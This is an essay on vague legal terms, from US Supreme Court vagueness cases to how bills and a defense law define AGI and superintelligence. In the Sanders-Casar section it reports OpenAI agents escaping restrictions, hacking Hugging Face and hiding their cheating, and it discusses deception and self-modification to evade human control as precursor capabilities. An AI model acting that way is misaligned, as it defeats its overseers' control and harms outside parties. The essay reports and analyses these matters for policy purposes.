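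The Court overturned the conviction. Chief Justice John Roberts, writing for six justices, reasoned that nobody would ordinarily describe what Bond did as chemical warfare, and that Congress would have spoken more clearly if it had wanted to make local assaults federal crimes. He thought courts could properly consider a defined term's ordinary meaning when the definition reaches far beyond it. Justice Antonin Scalia, joined on this point by two others, thought the definition clearly covered Bond's conduct, so the ordinary meaning was irrelevant. He would have overturned the conviction on constitutional grounds instead.

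Roberts relied heavily on the balance between federal and state power, which has no counterpart in a license between two companies, and courts normally respect the definitions that commercial parties write. Still, a judge might well look for a reason not to apply a definition that made a share-trading program "artificial general intelligence" because it had earned enough money. Drafters can state that the definition applies whether or not anyone would ordinarily call the system AGI. They can also avoid the term, which is why the control clause above refers to a "Reserved System", a label with no ordinary meaning that a judge could apply instead.

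## Vague statutory terms in American courts

American courts put limits on unclear statutes that they don't put on unclear contracts. Unlike the parties to a contract, most people never agreed to the statutes that bind them, and some statutes can send them to prison. The limits are fairly loose, and courts enforce nearly all of the many open terms in statutes.

Justice Elena Kagan's dissent in the U.S. Supreme Court case *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024) lists some reasons why statutes contain open terms. Congress may expect specialists in a government agency to fill in the details better than it could. Or the two sides may fail to agree and leave the outcome to whoever interprets the law later. Other gaps are accidents caused by sloppy drafting or questions nobody foresaw. In one of Kagan's examples, Congress ordered two agencies to reduce aircraft noise over the Grand Canyon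 and achieve "substantial restoration of the natural quiet". Somebody then had to decide how quiet the park should be, over how much of its area and for how many hours a day.

*AI, Law, and Otter Things* describes a related political motive for vagueness. Some words, such as "transparency", are so abstract and attractive that legislators with incompatible aims can all vote for them, leaving the conflict to the officials who later apply the law. More careful drafting would remove only some of this uncertainty, since Endicott (1997) argues in *The Use of Vague Language in Law and Adjudication* that vagueness can't be eliminated from law.

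### A clause that the Supreme Court gave up on

Courts derive the void-for-vagueness doctrine from the constitutional guarantee of due process. Under this doctrine, a criminal law is void if it fails to give ordinary people fair notice of what it punishes, or if it gives so little guidance that it invites arbitrary enforcement, leaving police officers, prosecutors and judges to decide for themselves whom to punish.

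The U.S. Supreme Court's *Johnson v. United States* (2015) shows how vague a law must be for the Court to strike it down. Samuel Johnson pleaded guilty to possessing a firearm as a convicted felon, a crime that normally carried at most ten years in prison. Under the Armed Career Criminal Act, three earlier convictions for violent felonies or serious drug offenses raised the sentence to between fifteen years and life. The Act counted burglary, arson, extortion and crimes involving explosives as violent felonies. A further provision, known as the residual clause, added any other crime that posed "a serious potential risk of physical injury" to somebody else. The government argued that one of Johnson's earlier convictions, for possessing a short-barreled shotgun, fell under this clause.

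A 1990 precedent required the judges to assess the crime in general rather than what Johnson had done with the shotgun, so they had to picture its "ordinary case" and estimate how dangerous that was. Justice Antonin Scalia, writing for six justices, thought this left grave uncertainty about how to measure the risk. In an earlier case about attempted burglary, nothing in the clause had favored either the majority's account, in which a homeowner gave chase and a violent struggle followed, or Scalia's account in dissent, in which the occupant yelled "Who's there?" and the burglar ran away.

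It was also unclear how much risk a crime had to pose to qualify. The four listed crimes gave little guidance because the danger they pose varies so widely. A burglar, for example, may enter an occupied house at night or an empty one in the afternoon. Scalia accepted that either uncertainty might have been tolerable alone, but together they forced judges to guess.

The Court had already tried four times to find a workable test:

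| Case | Earlier crime | Test | Violent felony? |
|---|---|---|---|
| *James* (2007) | Attempted burglary | Is it about as risky as the most similar listed crime? | Yes |
| *Begay* (2008) | Drunk driving | Is it typically "purposeful, violent, and aggressive"? | No |
| *Chambers* (2009) | Failing to report to prison | Do statistics show a serious risk of violence? | No |
| *Sykes* (2011) | Fleeing the police in a car | Common sense, supported by statistics | Yes |

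Each test resolved the case in which it was introduced but few others. Drunk driving doesn't resemble any of the listed crimes, and nobody has collected statistics for most offenses. Common sense didn't work better, because the Indiana law on fleeing the police covered both high-speed chases and drivers who merely failed to stop at once. The lower courts disagreed about which facts to consider. In conspiracy cases, some judges assessed only the danger of making an agreement, while others also considered the chance that the conspirators would carry it out. Scalia considered this disagreement stronger evidence of vagueness than disagreement about results, because even clear laws produce close cases.

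The government replied that some crimes are obviously dangerous, so the clause had some clear applications. Scalia answered that in 1921 the Court had struck down a law forbidding grocers to charge an "unjust or unreasonable rate", even though charging a thousand dollars for a pound of sugar would clearly have broken it. By the same reasoning, prosecutors could not save a vague criminal law about AGI just by describing a machine that everyone would accept as AGI.

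The government also warned that dozens of other criminal laws use phrases such as "substantial risk". Scalia did not doubt that these laws were generally valid, because nearly all of them apply to what a defendant actually did on a particular occasion. For example, if a man fires a gun near a road, a jury can hear how close the cars were and how many people were in them. Few of these laws tie the phrase to a confusing list of examples, as the residual clause did. Scalia compared that clause to a phrase about shades of red that lists "fire-engine red, light pink, maroon, navy blue" as examples.

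Justice Samuel Alito, dissenting, would have upheld the clause by applying it to each defendant's actual conduct. The majority refused, partly because the Act refers to convictions and partly because the records of an old guilty plea may not show what happened. Justice Clarence Thomas would have left the clause in place and held only that possessing a shotgun was too remote from any injury to fall under it. On SCOTUSblog, Rory Little asked whether the real problem was the requirement to judge crimes in general. That requirement was certainly a large part of the problem, since "serious potential risk" is not much vaguer than the phrases the Court left alone. In *Sessions v. Dimaya* (2018), the Court found the same combination of an imagined ordinary case and an unclear threshold of risk in a clause used in immigration law, and struck that clause down too, although deportation is not a criminal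 punishment.

### Which waters need a permit?

Courts can also leave a vague trigger in force for decades without making clear to people whether it applies to them. The Clean Water Act of 1972 requires a permit for discharging pollutants, including soil and rock used as fill, into "navigable waters". The Act defines these as "the waters of the United States", which omits the limiting word "navigable". Everyone agrees that the Mississippi is included, but there are disputes over wetlands, ditches and streams that are dry for part of the year.

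John Rapanos filled wetlands on his land in Michigan without a permit, though the nearest navigable water was at least eleven miles away. When his case reached the Supreme Court in 2006, no opinion won five votes. Justice Antonin Scalia and three other justices would have limited the Clean Water Act to relatively permanent bodies of water and wetlands with a continuous surface connection to them. Four dissenters accepted the much broader view of the Army Corps of Engineers, which issues permits for fill. Justice Anthony Kennedy would have required a "significant nexus" between a wetland and navigable water, meaning that the wetland, alone or together with similar wetlands nearby, significantly affected the water's chemical, physical or biological condition.

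Kennedy voted with Scalia's group to send the case back, which was a win for Rapanos but left landowners with two tests. Lower courts generally used Kennedy's test or accepted either. In 2015 the Obama administration issued a broad definition that relied on Kennedy's approach, but court orders kept it from taking effect in much of the country. The first Trump administration replaced it in 2020 with a narrower one, closer to Scalia's. A federal judge in Arizona struck that down in 2021, and the Biden administration brought back Kennedy's significant nexus test in January 2023. A farmer might have needed a permit for the same wetland in some of those years and not in others, although Congress had not changed the relevant words.

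The Supreme Court finally chose a test in *Sackett v. EPA* in May 2023. Michael and Chantell Sackett had bought a building lot near Priest Lake in Idaho in 2004 and begun filling it with dirt and rocks. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) ordered them to restore the site and threatened penalties of more than $40,000 a day. It argued that the lot contained wetlands near a ditch that fed a creek, which fed the lake. All nine justices ruled for the Sacketts, and five adopted Scalia's test from 2006.

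Alito's majority opinion shows how concern about vagueness can affect a court's reading of a statute even when the court doesn't strike it down. He objected that the significant-nexus test gave landowners little notice of their duties under a law with severe criminal penalties. Scalia's test is easier to apply, because an owner can usually look for a surface connection. But like other rules, it can exclude important cases. Justice Brett Kavanaugh, writing for four justices, pointed out that it leaves out wetlands separated from a river by a levee, even though they can be very important for flood control and water quality. The test also leaves some doubt, since "relatively permanent" doesn't specify how many weeks a year a stream has to flow.

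The term is vague because water gives way to land gradually. The two sides also wanted different things from the Act, so a survey of wetlands could not have ended their dispute. One side gave priority to water quality, and the other to property rights and the states' control over land. Each change of definition favored one of these aims.

### Courts, agencies and the power to define

While the definition of "waters" was changing, courts generally had to defer to agencies on unclear statutes under the Supreme Court's 1984 decision in *Chevron*. The case concerned permits for a "stationary source" of air pollution, which could mean each piece of polluting equipment or a whole plant. If it meant the whole plant, a company could add a polluting machine without a permit as long as it cut emissions elsewhere on the site. The Court held that when a statute was unclear, judges had to accept any reasonable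 interpretation by the agency in charge, even if they would have read the statute differently.

The U.S. Supreme Court overruled *Chevron* in *Loper Bright* by six votes to three. Chief Justice John Roberts relied on the Administrative Procedure Act of 1946, which directs courts to decide "all relevant questions of law". He also argued that *Chevron* had never worked, because deference to an agency depended on finding a statute ambiguous and judges could not agree on what ambiguity was. Some judges found it often and others almost never, and forty years of litigation had not given the term a stable meaning. Judges may still consider an agency's view, especially if the agency has held it consistently since the law was new or if it rests on technical expertise, but they no longer have to accept it.

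Roberts and Kagan also disagreed about whether an unclear statute has one correct meaning. Roberts held that every statute has a "single, best meaning", fixed when Congress enacts it, and that judges can find it with the ordinary tools of interpretation. This resembles Dworkin's view that a disputed legal question can have a right answer. Kagan thought that some phrases have several reasonable readings and that Congress has chosen none of them. Her view more naturally describes a statute that used "AGI" without defining it, since the term could refer to either the ability to do paid work or the speed of learning. Roberts's view would still govern the case, so a court would have to choose one reading as the best, and an agency with AI expertise could only try to persuade it.

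Congress can avoid this by giving an agency express power to define the term. Roberts accepted such laws and gave examples. One requires companies to notify the Nuclear Regulatory Commission of defects that could create a "substantial safety hazard", which the commission defines by regulation. Another exempts from federal wage rules some workers who provide companionship to old or infirm people, and lets the Secretary of Labor define the terms. Under such a statute, the court decides how far the agency's power extends and checks that the agency stayed within it and reasoned properly, rather than looking for the best definition of the term itself.

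Congress can let an agency define a vague term by adding a few words to the statute. If a statute applied to "artificial general intelligence, as defined by regulations of the Secretary of Commerce", the Secretary could choose a measure, publish it and revise it as the technology changed. A court could still reject a definition so broad that it covered spam filters. It might also doubt that Congress had meant to give the Secretary control of a whole industry, because the Supreme Court expects Congress to use clear language when it gives an agency powers of great economic and political significance.

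It is too early to know how strictly courts will supervise such grants. The Congressional Research Service's *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo and the Future of Agency Interpretations* suggests that judges may become more willing to find that a statute delegates authority, which would weaken the ruling's effect. Mulvey (2026), in *A New Age Dawns on First Street*, treats how courts will police delegations as a largely open question. He represented the winning side in *Loper Bright*, so he has little reason to exaggerate the uncertainty it left.

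When Congress leaves a definition to an agency, a new administration can change it, as the history of "waters" shows, but people can at least read the current one. The Clean Water Act never expressly told the EPA or the Corps to define "the waters of the United States", so landowners had to follow the agencies' rules without knowing whether a court would replace them.

### Waldron's defense of open terms

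Waldron values open terms because they make people deliberate, whereas the discussion so far has treated them as a drawback that legislators accept because they can't agree or can't foresee the future. His main example is a law against driving faster than is reasonable, which the Ohio Supreme Court considered in *State v. Schaeffer* in 1917. Courts have mostly accepted such laws. *State v. Pilcher*, a 1981 Utah case, cites *Schaeffer* among a long series of decisions upholding them, and also cites one Georgia decision to the contrary.

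A Montana case is a counterexample. In March 1996, a patrol officer followed Rudy Stanko for eight miles as he drove his nearly new Camaro at 85 miles per hour on a dry, almost empty highway. State law required drivers to go no faster than was "reasonable and proper", taking into account traffic, brakes, the vehicle's weight, the road and the view ahead. The officer thought 85 was too fast for a narrow road with hills and curves but didn't say what speed would have been reasonable.

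In *State v. Stanko*, justices of the Montana Supreme Court asked the state's attorney general what speed a driver could safely assume was legal on a clear day with little traffic. He answered that it depended on the circumstances and the officer's judgment. When a justice asked, "So I just don't know?", he replied, "You don't know, but you have a lot of good guidance". The court struck down the speed provision in 1998. The statute listed several factors but not how to weigh them, and about 190 officers were each applying their own judgment. A dissenting justice observed that Montana's drivers had apparently understood the law for forty-three years.

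Waldron could fairly reply that a standard is supposed to work without a number, and the dissent is right that a law can guide most people well even if nobody can state its exact limit. But Stanko had thought about his speed. He testified that he had been extra careful because he knew the officer was there, and he was convicted because the officer and two juries judged his speed differently. The guidance failed where Waldron himself says it is weak, when citizens and officials are likely to disagree. The court left Montana's reckless and careless driving laws in place, so drivers who endangered others still faced punishment.

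Critics often say that open terms violate the rule of law. Waldron replies that the rule of law is itself a contested ideal, and that clear rules are only one conception of it. He develops this view in *Is the Rule of Law an Essentially Contested Concept (in Florida)?*, drawing on the dispute over Florida's votes in the 2000 presidential election, when both sides used the phrase freely. Katherine Harris, the Republican official who certified George W. Bush's victory, called the rule of law "the true victor". Her critics thought a partisan official's use of discretion had undermined it. Supporters of Al Gore saw his lawsuits as an exercise of legal rights, while James Baker, speaking for Bush, said that the rule of law must prevail and "the lawyers must go home".

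People also disagreed about how to count ballots. A rule might tell officials to count a ballot if the small piece of card the voter had tried to punch out was hanging by one corner, while a standard would tell them to look for the voter's intention. Some people thought that leaving this judgment to the counters violated the rule of law, and others thought that reasoned judgment within a legal framework was what the rule of law meant. Waldron saw this as a disagreement about the core of the concept, not its borderline cases.

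Waldron also changes Gallie's account by doubting that the rule of law has an exemplar. He thinks the disputants instead share a problem that has occupied people since Aristotle, namely how to make laws rule instead of men. He calls the rule of law a "solution-concept" because the rival conceptions are rival proposals for solving that problem. On this view, AGI could be essentially contested even though many people who use the term don't treat the human mind as an exemplar. But they would still need to share a problem, and a company that wants to automate office work and a legislator who wants to prevent a catastrophe don't obviously share one.

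Waldron (2021), in *The Rule of Law as an Essentially Contested Concept*, maintains that arguments over the rule of law have enriched people's understanding of it. That seems true of an ideal that scholars have debated for centuries. But later generations get most of the benefit, and Waldron admits in the Florida article that disputes can also make things worse. The presidential candidates in 2000 needed a count within weeks. In *Bush v. Gore*, the Supreme Court objected that Florida's counties were applying the voter-intention standard differently, and it stopped the recount.

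### Severe penalties and acts that nobody can undo

A driver who misjudges a reasonable speed usually pays a fine and drives more slowly next time. Thinking through what a vague term means helps much less when the first mistake can bring fifteen years in prison. Careful people will avoid anything the law might cover, including useful things legislators never meant to forbid, and reckless people may take the risk in the hope that a court will be lenient.

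A severe penalty alone has never made a standard void, though. In a 1913 antitrust case that Scalia cited in *Johnson*, Justice Oliver Wendell Holmes remarked that people's fates often depend on correctly estimating a matter of degree, and that the penalty for a mistake can be death. For example, someone who kills in self-defense must have judged the danger reasonably. But juries in such cases examine a particular fight, and judges can draw on a long line of earlier cases. A law needs more of this support from particular facts and precedent when its penalty is heavier.

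In a 1982 case about a shop that sold drug paraphernalia, the Supreme Court also said that a vague law is more acceptable if it punishes only people who knew what they were doing. The Court tolerated more vagueness in laws with civil penalties and in rules for businesses, which can study the law in advance and may be able to ask an official for a ruling. Large AI developers have plenty of lawyers and could do both.

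A court applies a standard after the event, which is too late if a company has already published the weights of a dangerous model and thousands of people have copied them. For irreversible acts like this, a permit is better than a later judgment because an official has to decide before anyone acts. The applicant then needs a prompt and reliable answer, which landowners with wetlands often could not get.

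Precedent helps only if each decision answers the same question as the last. Delaware judges interpreting "material adverse effect" kept asking how badly a real company's long-term earnings had suffered, so later rulings built on earlier ones. The four decisions on the residual clause did not build on one another, because each used a new test to assess a hypothetical crime. A known decision-maker can make up for a lack of precedent, as the Nuclear Regulatory Commission does by publishing a definition. Montana's drivers, by contrast, had to anticipate the opinions of 190 officers.

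A criminal ban on developing AGI would have almost none of these supports. No court has ruled on the term, and a judge would have to decide both how to measure general intelligence and how much of it is enough, as judges had to do with risk under the residual clause. If the ban applied before a developer had finished its system, the judge would also have to imagine what the finished system could have done. A much rougher definition could work in a law that required companies to report completed systems meeting an agency's published test, with a moderate civil fine for not reporting. The agency would be judging an existing system, and a company that was unsure could file the report anyway.

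## AGI and superintelligence in United States statutes and bills

American courts would find a criminal ban on AGI hard to apply, but legislators have also used the term for much less risky purposes. In December 2025, Congress used the term "artificial general intelligence" in a defense law without defining it. Three bills do define AGI or superintelligence. One would only have the Pentagon study AGI, while another would make building superintelligence punishable by prison.

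| Text | Term | Definition | What depends on it |
|---|---|---|---|
| S. 2604 (bill, July 2025) | AGI | Potential to match or exceed human intelligence across most cognitive tasks | The subject of a Pentagon committee's work |
| Section 1535 (law, December 2025) | AGI | None | Part of the subject of a Pentagon committee's work |
| S. 2938 (bill, September 2025) | Superintelligence | A list of three capabilities | Studies and advice to Congress |
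| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act (bill, September 2026) | Superintelligence | Beating humans in most domains or tasks, or being able to destroy or disempower humanity | A permanent ban, with up to 20 years in prison |

### A committee that can work without a definition

Congress passes a National Defense Authorization Act every year. Section 1535 of the act for fiscal year 2026, reproduced in AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1535* (2025), required the Secretary of Defense to set up an Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee by April 1, 2026. The deputy secretary and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff lead the committee, and most other members are senior officers and under secretaries.

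"Artificial general intelligence" appears four times in the committee's duties. The committee must write a policy for systems more advanced than any that exist, including those that "approach or achieve artificial general intelligence". It must also forecast technologies that "could enable" AGI, assess any pursuit of AGI by U.S. adversaries, and prepare defenses against their use of it. The section defines "artificial intelligence" and "innovation ecosystem", but not AGI.

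An earlier version, the U.S. Senate's *S. 2604* (2025), defined AGI as systems "with the potential to match or exceed human intelligence across most cognitive tasks", as distinct from narrow systems built for specific tasks. The bill, which Senator Mike Rounds introduced that July, would have created an "Artificial General Intelligence Steering Committee" with much the same members and deadlines, and nearly all of that committee's duties concerned AGI. Congress lost little by dropping the definition, because the duties in the law it passed concern advanced AI more generally, and three of the law's four mentions of AGI only give it as an example of what the committee should consider.

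The committee can use an undefined term because AGI's arrival triggers no legal consequence. The dates when its report is due and its authority ends are both fixed, and nobody loses a license or goes to prison if its members are wrong about what AGI is. The members don't even have to agree, since they can plan for both a model that replaces most office staff and one that learns new skills as fast as a recruit. The phrase "approach or achieve" also covers systems that are only close to AGI, so the exact threshold matters even less.

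The missing definition could still make the work on adversaries hard to interpret. If the report estimates when China might achieve AGI, readers will need to know what the analysts counted as AGI, because a country could be ahead in automating paid work but behind in building machines that learn efficiently. The committee can solve this by stating one or more working definitions in the report.

Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold (2026), in *The NDAA*, found no public sign by June 30, 2026, that the Pentagon had set up the committee on time or that the committee had met, although the law doesn't require the Pentagon to announce either. In March, Senator Jim Banks had asked Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth for a briefing on the plans. The committee has no staff or budget of its own. It needs to meet only once every three months, so it may meet just three or four times before its report is due on January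 31, 2027. Basumallik and colleagues worry that its busy members will delegate the work to subordinates, who may satisfy Congress's formal requirements but postpone the difficult disagreements. The deputy secretary must publish the unclassified part of the report. The committee then continues until the end of 2027 but has nothing else it must deliver.

### Superintelligence as a subject of study

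Senator Josh Hawley's Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, or S. 2938, would have the Department of Energy test advanced AI systems. Legisletter's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025) gives its referral to the Senate's commerce committee on September 29, 2025, as the latest action. According to the summary by Congress Docket, a website that tracks bills, it defines artificial superintelligence as AI that enables:

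- autonomous operation over long periods;
- superhuman cognitive performance across domains;
- potential self-modification to get around human control.

If a system must meet all three conditions, as the summary implies, this definition is much narrower than one based on performance alone. An AI that beat every mathematician at proving theorems would not qualify if it couldn't run for long without supervision. But the self-modification condition is weaker than it looks, because "potential" could apply to any model that writes good code.

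Hardly anything in the bill depends directly on whether a particular system is superintelligent. The testing program would help Congress evaluate the risks of superintelligence and would propose options for government oversight, including possible nationalization. Within 360 days of enactment, the Secretary of Energy would also have to send Congress a detailed recommendation and update it every year. The department could give all of this advice without certifying that superintelligence exists.

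The duties on developers apply instead to "advanced artificial intelligence systems", a category based on the amount of computation used in training. Developers of these systems would have to take part in the program and hand over code, training data and model weights on request. Nobody could deploy such a system without complying, and the text before the U.S. Senate sets a fine of "not less than $1,000,000 per day". A company could work out whether it risked this fine without taking a position on superintelligence. It is sensible to use the disputed concept to guide research and a measurable quantity to determine who is liable.

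### The Sanders-Casar ban

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act on September 3, 2026, the day OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra. Their bill attached the heaviest penalties to the disputed concept, and they gave three different descriptions of what they wanted to ban.

Sanders and Casar's short summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, defined superintelligence as AI that can "match or exceed" what human minds do in "a broad range of domains or tasks". The definition also covered systems that someone could "easily" modify to have such capabilities. The press release from Sanders' office, *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, referred to systems that "surpass human intelligence". In a post quoted in Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI*, Sanders called superintelligence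 "an artificial mind smarter than any human". A model that only equalled an ordinary office worker at a wide range of mental tasks would fit the summary's definition but neither of the other descriptions.

The summary's second definition covered AI that could bring about "the disempowerment of humanity", for example by "overthrowing or undermining" the American government. Undermining a government is much easier than disempowering humanity, and a system that produced very effective propaganda might arguably undermine one.

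The sponsors published the full text on September 23. According to *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* (Stan, 2026), the bill now applies to a system that exceeds human cognitive performance in most domains or tasks, or that could plan and carry out the destruction or disempowerment of humanity. The earlier definition also covered systems that only matched human performance, and it used "a broad range" instead of "most".

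The ban on building or deploying superintelligence would be permanent. The bill would also pause work on advanced AI, which it identifies by training compute, until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence has staff and rules in place. Companies would then need a charter from the department to build or sell advanced AI. Cappelletti (2026) reported in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* that some violations could bring up to 20 years in prison. According to the September 3 summary, the penalties would also apply to attempts, companies could face "the corporate death penalty" (presumably forced dissolution), and the department would supervise the destruction of any superintelligence.

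One bill defines superintelligence in much the same way that another defines AGI. The first definition in the September 3 summary is very close to the definition of AGI in S. 2604 and, if anything, looser, since a broad range of tasks can be fewer than most tasks. The published version is stricter but still resembles the definition of AGI in the 2019 contract between Microsoft and OpenAI, except that it measures cognitive performance instead of economically valuable work. This makes the bill's test easier to pass in one respect, because a machine could meet it without being able to do plumbing or nursing.

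Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) explains that people generally use "superintelligence" for AI that surpasses AGI, which would equal human reasoning. By that usage, Sanders and Casar's proposed ban on superintelligence would also cover much AGI.

### Would the ban cover models already on sale?

The answer depends mostly on which humans one compares the models with. The Microsoft contract had the same problem. This table gives the likely result for Astra if a court had to decide.

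| Comparison | September 3 summary | Published bill |
|---|---|---|
| An average adult | Very probably covered | Arguable |
| An experienced professional in each field | Arguable | Probably not covered |
| The best human in each field | Probably not covered | Not covered |

An average adult can't write working software, translate between dozens of languages or solve very hard mathematics problems, and Astra does all of these well. These tasks are a broad range by any ordinary standard, so Astra would very probably have been illegal under the September 3 definition on the day both appeared. Under the published bill, prosecutors would have to prove that Astra outperforms an average adult in *most* domains or tasks. OpenAI's lawyers would point out that Astra failed most of the professional tasks on AutomationBench, and prosecutors would ask how many of those tasks an average adult could complete.

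Experienced professionals are harder to beat. Astra could fail against them in most fields and still match them in enough of them that people could argue about what counts as a broad range. Even an extraordinary result in mathematics doesn't settle the matter, because mathematics is only one domain. *Sam Altman Says He's Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast* (Landymore, 2026) mentions one such result, the AI-written proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a problem about prime numbers that mathematicians had failed to solve for more than 160 years.

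The phrase "domains or tasks" is also ambiguous, because counting domains can give a different result from counting tasks. Suppose officials divide mental work into 10 domains containing 100 tasks, and 60 of the tasks belong to just two domains, programming and writing. A system that beats humans at every task in those two domains and at nothing else would outperform them on 60% of the tasks but in only 20% of the domains. Prosecutors would count tasks, while the defense would count domains. Courts usually resolve serious doubt about a criminal law in the defendant's favor, but engineers would have to decide what to build before any court had ruled.

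The September 3 clause about easy modification would make their decision even harder. Astra's score on the ARC-AGI-3 games rose sharply with different software around the model. If writing such software counts as an easy modification, a developer has to consider everything customers might build around its product.

A judge might avoid these problems by relying on ordinary meaning, as Chief Justice Roberts did with the definition of a chemical weapon in *Bond v. United States*. Few people would call a good office assistant a superintelligence, so a judge could conclude that Congress didn't mean to ban such assistants. But the ordinary meaning may be changing. Roll Call reported that President Trump announced, in the week the bill came out, that he would call AI "superintelligence" because "artificial" makes it sound fake. If officials start using the word for all AI, its ordinary meaning will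 no longer narrow the definition.

### For and against a broad ban

Supporters can admit that the definition covers some harmless systems and still defend it, because nobody knows how capable a system must be before people lose control of it. If legislators set the threshold far above today's models, the first system to cross it may be one that nobody can switch off. A threshold that is too low would deprive society of some benefits for a time, but Congress could raise it later. A human-level system might also help its developers build a far more capable one, so a ban that starts near human level would interrupt that process earlier.

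Sanders argues that if AI companies' leaders say they are losing control of the technology, it is irresponsible to let them make it more powerful. In a press release, the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders cites an incident in July in which more than 1,000 OpenAI agents got onto the internet on their own and coordinated to get around the company's restrictions. OpenAI took nearly two weeks to notice. The office also notes that Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic each promised to stop or pause development if they could not make it safe, and complains that none has taken meaningful steps to honor this. Some of the companies' employees agree with the sponsors. Cappelletti quotes Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, a safety researcher at OpenAI, who thinks that superintelligence could go extremely right or extremely wrong and that "we shouldn't be playing such games".

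The most common argument against the ban is that China would continue while the United States stopped. Trump told the United Nations that whoever wins superintelligence wins. Sanders replies that Ronald Reagan negotiated a nuclear treaty with Mikhail Gorbachev. The bill would also direct the government to seek agreements banning superintelligence everywhere. These points address the objection for people who think China would sign and keep such an agreement, but the ban would bind American companies even if China never did.

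Another objection is that the ban would block valuable technology. Casar looks forward to medical breakthroughs and told reporters that the bill would not pause all AI. A specialized model that designs drugs would remain legal, since it doesn't beat humans in most domains. But if general systems prove much better at research than specialized ones, the ban would rule out the most useful tools. Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the Alliance for Secure AI, praised the sponsors for taking superintelligence seriously but wanted "a more measured approach".

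A broad definition with severe penalties also lets prosecutors choose whom to charge. If the ban arguably covered a model that millions of people use, the government could hardly charge everyone who had worked on it. Congress could limit the risk of selective prosecution by exempting models released before a certain date and by requiring the department to warn a developer before anyone brings charges. Supporters who want a safety margin would lose very little by accepting both changes.

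Much of the disagreement is about how capable AI must be before humans could lose control of it. People who expect this to happen soon after AI reaches human level will give up many benefits for a margin of safety. That margin will seem wasteful to people who think only a vastly superhuman system could escape control. Cappelletti thought the bill was unlikely to pass the Republican-controlled Congress.

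### Defining a system by the catastrophe it could cause

Katalina Hernandez, a lawyer who has worked for technology companies, had earlier criticized proposals to ban AGI that define it as any AI that could lead to human extinction. She argued that a ban can't be enforced in advance if it defines AGI by its final outcome, because nobody can show that a system meets the definition until the catastrophe happens, and nobody would be left to enforce the law after an extinction. She wants legislators to ban precursors instead, meaning specific capabilities that make a catastrophe possible, such as replicating without human help, seizing resources or systematically deceiving people.

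Hernandez takes nuclear arms control as her model. Its inspectors check measurable quantities, such as 8 kilograms of plutonium, rather than look for "weapons that might end humanity". She also thinks that fines alone would fail, because large companies treat them as a cost of doing business and employ lawyers to help them go as far as the law allows, as they do with taxes.

The Sanders-Casar bill answers part of this objection. Its second definition covers what a system could do, so the government could act before the system does it. Criminal law treats bombs the same way by making them illegal to possess. But the police can recognize a bomb from its parts, while nobody can tell from a model's weights whether it could overthrow a government. Testers would have to infer this from smaller tasks, such as breaking into a protected network or persuading an employee to ignore a rule, and somebody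 would have to decide how many successes are enough. Officials could act in time only if they had the kind of list that Hernandez recommends.

The bill seems to contain such a list. Roll Call reports that it bans systems with "superintelligence precursor characteristics", which include the capacity to help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, to deceive humans, or to modify their own functions. Stan describes self-modification more mildly, as a warning sign. If the bill does ban systems with these precursors, the ban may affect existing models more than the definition of superintelligence does. According to Axios, OpenAI's agents tried to hide their cheating when they escaped from a safety exercise and hacked the company Hugging Face. They showed a capacity to deceive humans, yet few people would call them superintelligent. A usable definition of this precursor has to specify how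 much deception counts, under what conditions and in which test.

Some of Hernandez's critics think she asks too much of campaigners, who can demand a ban and leave the wording to legislators. Supporters of the 1994 federal assault weapons ban campaigned with a short phrase, but the statute listed particular guns, physical features and magazines holding more than ten rounds. Hernandez answers that legislators will ask campaigners exactly what they want to prohibit, and that "anything that leads to extinction" doesn't help a drafter. A precise list can also miss its purpose. Under the gun law, powerful semi-automatic hunting rifles stayed legal if they lacked the listed features. Physicists could calculate how much plutonium a bomb needs, but nobody has a comparable figure for AI, so any list of precursors will be partly a guess.

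Other critics doubt that precision deters companies at all. A lawyer working in Tokyo cited Japan's tax authority, which penalizes companies that obey the letter of a rule while defeating its purpose. It publishes answers to companies' questions but doesn't consider itself bound by them if somebody exploits a loophole in bad faith. Companies therefore have good reason to avoid borderline conduct. This approach may work for taxes, where a mistake costs money and the authority has a reputation for professionalism. It would be much harder to defend for a crime that carries 20 years in prison, given the American doctrine against vague criminal laws. A company could also move its research to a country with clearer rules.

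A more radical reply is to reverse the burden of proof and count every system as AGI unless its developer can show that it cannot be AGI. Critics objected that the same rule would treat a glass of tap water as a nuclear weapon until someone proved otherwise. A regulator could avoid such absurd results by exempting some classes in advance, such as any model no more capable than those already on sale.

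The charter system in the Sanders-Casar bill does something similar for advanced AI. Companies would submit a plan before development and get final approval before public release, so officials would examine each system before anyone had committed a crime. Prosecutors could also charge a company with building a system without a charter, which is far easier to prove than building a superintelligence.

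### OpenAI's limits without a threshold

On November 30, 2026, Altman and Brockman proposed a different kind of restriction in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, which calls for limits on "how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people". While Sanders and Casar would prohibit anyone from building superintelligence, Altman and Brockman expect AI companies to build it and want to limit how capable it becomes after that. They add that they would rather never build superintelligence than lose control of it.

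Under their proposal, the limits can rise as safety methods improve and human abilities grow, and a company has to show that it has sufficient safeguards before it passes each threshold. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, points out that the post doesn't specify where the first limit should be, who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that didn't comply. The only guidance is that the first threshold should depend on whether people can still monitor what the models do. Downes (2026), in *People must remain in control of the future*, a commentary with the same title, calls the proposal a fancy way of saying there are no limits.

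That fairly describes its present legal effect, because nobody could break a limit that has no set value. But a scale with many thresholds has an advantage over a ban on superintelligence. Companies and governments could agree to stop at a certain score without agreeing on what to call that score.

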